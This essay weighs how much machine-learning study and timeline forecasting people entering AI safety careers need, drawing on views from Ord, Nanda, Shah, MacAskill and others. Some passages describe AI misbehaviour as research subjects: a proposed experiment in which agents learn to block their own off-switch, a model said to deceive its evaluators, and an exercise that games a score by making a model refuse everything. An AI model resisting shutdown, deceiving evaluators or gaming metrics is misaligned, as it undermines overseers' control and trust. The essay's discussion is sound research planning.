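A 150-hour university course takes up 0.2% of a 40-year career of 80,000 hours, but 1.5% of a five-year career. A recent Harvard graduate who expected a career of less than a decade avoided nearly all time-consuming courses, except obviously useful ones such as linear algebra and introductory statistics, and spent the time on supervised AI safety research. The graduate mostly stood by this choice, but regretted not learning enough statistics for later work.

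The graduate also asked friends who wanted to drop out because of AGI what they would do instead. The graduate encouraged those with a full-time job in AI safety to leave, but was doubtful about those who only planned to study alone and look for work, because they could do both while enrolled. Staying enrolled until an offer comes makes sense for a wide range of AGI arrival dates, so these students could choose well without a better timeline.

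### Whether timelines deserve so much attention

Miles Brundage, then working on AI policy at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that many people were putting too much effort into timelines. Surveys and reports had already shown that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and more of them probably wouldn't persuade people who still doubted it. He thought any reasonable date called for mostly the same work, including better risk assessment, safety research, and getting competent people into companies and governments.

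He and his colleagues had also been highly confident that AI would get much better at generating text and images between 2020 and 2022. It did, but their foresight hadn't helped them prepare much. People still had to examine each new system, find risks that nobody had foreseen, and coordinate with other organisations.

One commenter gave the good counterexample that some projects could use up a large foundation's whole budget, and doubling the probability of AGI within ten years might justify spending twice as much on them. A technology that takes 30 years to have an effect also loses more than half of its value if the median date for AGI is 20 years away. Brundage said he would mention large spending decisions as a prominent exception if he rewrote the piece.

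He had also acknowledged that very different timelines, such as one year and 100 years, would call for different actions. In 2022 few people had to take the one-year case seriously. That case is more relevant now, at least to anyone who gives much weight to the AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, goes further and thinks a plan is too fragile if every new forecast changes it. She has seen people abandon projects that would have done most of their good around 2029, then spend months looking for something faster, which usually turned out to be worse. She thinks they treat the median date as a deadline, when they should add up what a project achieves each year, including the years after the median.

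For example, suppose a project would produce 1 unit of impact in 2027, 2 in 2028 and 4 in 2029, and there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives at the end of 2028 and makes later work useless. The expected total by the end of 2029 is 1 + 2 + 0.5 × 4, or 5. A faster project that takes six months to find and then produces 2 units a year would yield 1 + 2 + 0.5 × 2, or 4. Even if AGI were certain to arrive at the end of 2028, the two projects would tie at 3.

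Elmore's advice suits her own work, since asking for a pause makes sense under many timelines. It is less suited to someone choosing between a job and a five-year doctorate. One critic agreed that people plan too much around the median, but thought narrower estimates would still be very useful. The critic also thought published forecasts had persuaded people in government to pay attention. Elmore replied that forecasts invite quibbling and create panic. The two were partly discussing different things, because a forecast can persuade officials without changing what a campaigner should do.

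### Planning for several dates

Toby Ord, whose own 80% interval runs from three to 100 years, thinks people should plan for the whole range. He warns against picking whichever credible date is most convenient, and compares this to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the nearby volcano will erupt next year. He also thinks waiting for certainty is a mistake, because the uncertainty will probably last until it is too late to do much.

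Slow projects can still be worthwhile even if AGI might arrive early. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving in that time. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He once decided against writing another book because AGI seemed too close, and now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time after they account for timelines.

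Ord's approach makes it less necessary to study ML just to forecast AI timelines. Kokotajlo had worked on timelines for years, and the distribution Ord quoted from him still had an 80% interval spanning more than two decades. A beginner who studies for six months may well reach a different median, but shouldn't expect a narrow range. If a plan already works over most of that range, a new median won't change it.

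*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 essay published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applies this kind of reasoning to a master's degree in public policy. The student would be enrolled during 2027 and 2028, then be 40% more effective until the end of 2036, when the degree would stop making a difference. Assuming a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, taking the degree and starting work immediately are equally good. Starting immediately gives seven years of work, while the degree leaves five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness, which is equivalent to seven.

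Replacing the single date with a distribution makes the degree slightly better. The essay then considers when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since they won't make them all in the year a particular system arrives. It uses rough figures from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and gives extra weight to the years in which one person's work might matter most.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Weight | Share after weighting |
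|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the weights, a student who takes the degree loses the 15% before 2029 and gains 40% of the next 45%, which is 18%, so the degree is slightly better. Moving three percentage points of importance from the middle periods to the years before 2029 would reverse the result. With the weights, the student loses 44% and gains about 17%, so the degree is clearly worse.

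The choice therefore depends heavily on the weight of 3 for the years before 2029, since any weight above 1.2 makes the degree a mistake. *Timelines to what?* adapted its weights from a survey on a slightly different question and warns that they may be totally wrong. If 3 is right, the share of important decisions before 2029 would have to fall from 15% to about 7% for the degree to be the better choice, so a small improvement in the timeline wouldn't matter. A small improvement could change the choice if the weight is close to 1.

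### Whether short timelines offer more leverage

In this debate, "leverage" means how much good someone can do if a given timeline is right, regardless of how likely that timeline is. *Timelines to what?* uses Greenblatt's arguments that leverage is higher under short timelines. Few people are working on the problem now, but many more probably will be if AGI takes longer. It's also easier to aim work at today's companies, methods and political leaders than to guess what they will be in 2040.

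One reply to Ord made a similar case and added that short timelines are more dangerous, so there is more risk to remove. Its writer gave AI research a 25% chance of being fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and thought most people should focus on short timelines. Work aimed at short timelines would mostly still be useful if AGI came later, while work aimed at long timelines would be less useful if AGI came soon.

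Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor disagree in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they describe as a rough research note. They compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They agree that a person may be able to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more if timelines are short. But the benefit of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one:

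benefit = reduction in the probability of takeover × value of the future without a takeover

They estimate that the second factor is 30% to 50% higher in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, mainly because very fast progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It is lower again in the 2045 world, mostly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. For the short timeline to offer more leverage, a person who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would have to reduce it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

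MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that researchers and policymakers with a lot of relevant knowledge can do this if they are able to start immediately. Money is harder to use quickly, so they think funders have more leverage under medium timelines, when there is time to build organisations and perhaps to pay for AI labour. For work on improving the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, they favour timelines of ten years or more. The two sides are closer than they look, since the writer who replied to Ord said they had most sympathy for a counterargument of this last kind.

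Their 30% to 50% comes from judgements about China, concentrated power and the value of possible futures, and few readers could check it. But the way they distinguish between people matters to anyone considering a year of studying ML. The strongest argument for acting on short timelines applies to people who can already contribute, and someone who needs a year of training first would miss much of the period when they were supposed to have extra leverage.

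Two people with the same timeline may therefore need different plans. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney advises people at leading AI companies and in key government jobs to focus more on very short timelines, and secondary school students to focus more on longer ones. A 16-year-old can do little about AI in 2027, so learning mathematics properly is sensible even if they think AGI may well arrive by then.

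### How much study people recommend

Advice on how much ML to study varies widely, partly because people have different goals in mind. On one forum, an undergraduate said they had a strong view of alignment but didn't know enough ML to form their own view of which decade AGI would arrive in, so they had to defer to others. Someone replied that this was fixable, and guessed that the undergraduate might need only six months to develop coherent models of timelines. The guess was about one person, and a coherent model can still be wrong.

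Neel Nanda suggests spending about 10% of working time in the long run on strategy and forming views, and more when a big career decision is close. But he doesn't expect quick results. He describes a PhD as several years of training that gives someone an inside view of one research area, and he thinks the question of whether AGI threatens human survival is harder than most theses. After more than a year of full-time safety research, he was still very confused about that question.

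A few weeks of studying machine learning can help someone follow arguments about alignment, though it won't give them a date for AGI. In *Which ML skills are useful for finding a new AIS research agenda?* ("AIS" is AI safety), an experienced software engineer reported on about 13 days of catching up on ML and mathematics, which included building and training GPT-2. The engineer learned that training scores a model only on how well it predicts the next piece of text, that models have so many parameters that it is hard to work out what they are doing, and that nobody could say in advance which training settings would work best.

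| Person | Amount | Approximate hours | Purpose or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 13 days | 100 | Trained GPT-2 and learned some facts relevant to alignment |
| Nanda | 10% of working time | 200 a year | Strategy and forming views |
| Writer of the forum reply | 6 months | 1,000 if full-time | Coherent models of timelines |
| Nanda, on a PhD | Several years | 8,000 over four years | An inside view of one research area |

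At Nanda's 10%, the six months in the forum reply would take five years. So someone who follows his advice while working another job will defer to others on timelines for years.

Becoming useful takes less time than forming a view. In a summary of a podcast episode with Benjamin Todd, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes Todd's advice on moving into work on AI risk within months and says people don't need to be technical to help. Qureshi also recommends a guide to getting into AI safety in three months, written by an adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

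Rohin Shah bases his standard on what people can do instead of how long they study. He thinks it's enough for people outside research to understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to new questions. He once considered a more specific test of whether they could describe an experiment that shows an AI pursuing something useful for almost any goal, such as staying switched on. They would have to describe it in enough detail for a programmer to start on it today.

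For example, someone might propose training an agent to collect coins in a small grid, with a switch that sometimes turns the agent off unless the agent blocks it first. They would repeat this with agents trained to collect other objects, and again with the switch disconnected. If the agents learned to block the switch whatever they were collecting, but ignored it when it was disconnected, the experiment would have shown that agents with different goals can learn to avoid being turned off. A person could probably learn to write such a description in weeks, and a programmer would quickly show them what they had left vague.

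### An ML professional who couldn't form a view

Extra technical study doesn't always help people form a view on AI risk. When Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen wrote *How I failed to form views on AI safety* in 2022, she had a master's degree in computer science, had specialised in ML, and had worked in the field for about five years. She also helped run Finland's effective altruism group, many of whose members worried about AI. She had read two of the best-known books on AI risk and taken an introductory programme with weekly discussions, but still couldn't say how important the risk was.

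Her job had made the worries hard to take seriously. The AI she worked with was useful but limited, while the AI in the arguments seemed to need no training data or working code. For a while she concluded that people were using "AI" to mean two separate things, so her own skills weren't relevant. She also told herself that she didn't know enough, then that she wasn't talented enough. She gave up the first excuse partly because other people had started citing her doubts to justify their own.

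Hyvärinen eventually concluded that social and emotional problems were stopping her. Either nearly everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong about the risk, or the movement she belonged to had made a huge mistake and she might have to leave it. In discussions she had begun to speak like the kind of person she thought AI safety enthusiasts would like, and was relieved afterwards that nobody had noticed. This let her take part, but she revised only the opinions she was pretending to hold, and her real doubts didn't change.

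The conversations often didn't help either. When she raised a doubt, people sent links that rarely dealt with it. When she asked friends what they had read before they were convinced, they usually said they had always found the subject important.

Her ML knowledge was still useful on narrower points. The programme's reading had described a model as deceiving its human evaluators, and she objected that the evaluators had only misjudged some images. The programme's designer agreed that the wording was ambiguous and changed it. By the end, she could also explain why a very intelligent system wouldn't automatically adopt human values, a problem that her university's online course understated.

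This is one person's experience from before ChatGPT, and it is more about how important AI risk is than when it will arrive. But another ML course would have done little for her. She planned to find someone who would explain what they actually believed and listen to her unpolished doubts, a conversation that would take an evening.

### What to be able to do in each role

Nobody has tested how much ML different jobs require, so the amounts here are rough judgements. The exercises are more useful than the amounts, because someone who can already do them can skip the course.

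A policy adviser or civil servant needs to understand a claim about AI well enough to know what would follow if it were true. They should be able to explain training, compute and benchmarks in plain words, say what a forecast assumes, and name the parts they have taken on trust. As an exercise, they could recalculate the forecast that AI will handle year-long tasks by mid-2028 using a slower doubling time, then write one page on which of their current decisions would change if the date were 2028, 2035 or 2045. Someone with ML experience should then mark the errors. Preparing for this exercise takes perhaps 50 hours. After that, common career advice is to become an expert on one relevant policy topic, and this will usually be more useful than learning more ML.

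**Field-building.** Nanda thinks people who run courses, groups and events can defer on hard technical questions as long as they say so. Their harder decisions are often about which projects to support. One online forum administrator already had a solid view that AGI mattered and might come soon, but didn't know which research deserved space and attention. A good exercise is to interview two alignment researchers who disagree, and summarise each one's argument until that researcher accepts the summary. Another is to summarise the arguments for a sceptic with ML experience, such as Hyvärinen, without sending any links. Field-builders might need about 100 hours, much of it in conversation.

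**Engineering.** Engineers need to train models, find out why a run has failed, and notice when a good score is misleading. They could start by training a small language model and writing down, before each run, how they expect a change in settings to affect the error. Next, they could reproduce a published alignment result on a small open model, then deliberately get a high score in a way that defeats the purpose, for instance by making the model refuse every request. An experienced programmer might need a few months. One alignment researcher advises people from physics and mathematics, who sometimes plan a long period of theory first, that deep learning is a much shallower field than they expect and that they can start almost immediately.

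A research lead has to choose problems and recognise early when an approach is failing, so Shah considers an inside view important for them even if it isn't especially accurate. Nanda agreed that his own advice had understated this, but thought people could develop the view on the job or during a PhD, while working under a mentor.

Nanda suggests setting a timer for an hour, writing out the case for the work, and challenging every step that seems doubtful. He also suggests spending ten hours on a small research question and publishing the result, because criticism and failure teach things that reading doesn't. The people who answered the software engineer recommended reading ML papers to learn which strategies tend to succeed. They also recommended studying older probabilistic models, whose mathematics still helps explain how reward-based training changes a language model.

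A prospective lead should also predict the results of experiments before running them, and record the predictions. If the lead is well calibrated, about 40 of 50 predictions made with 80% confidence should come true. Few researchers keep such a record, but a lead would learn more about their own judgement from a year of doing so than from another course.
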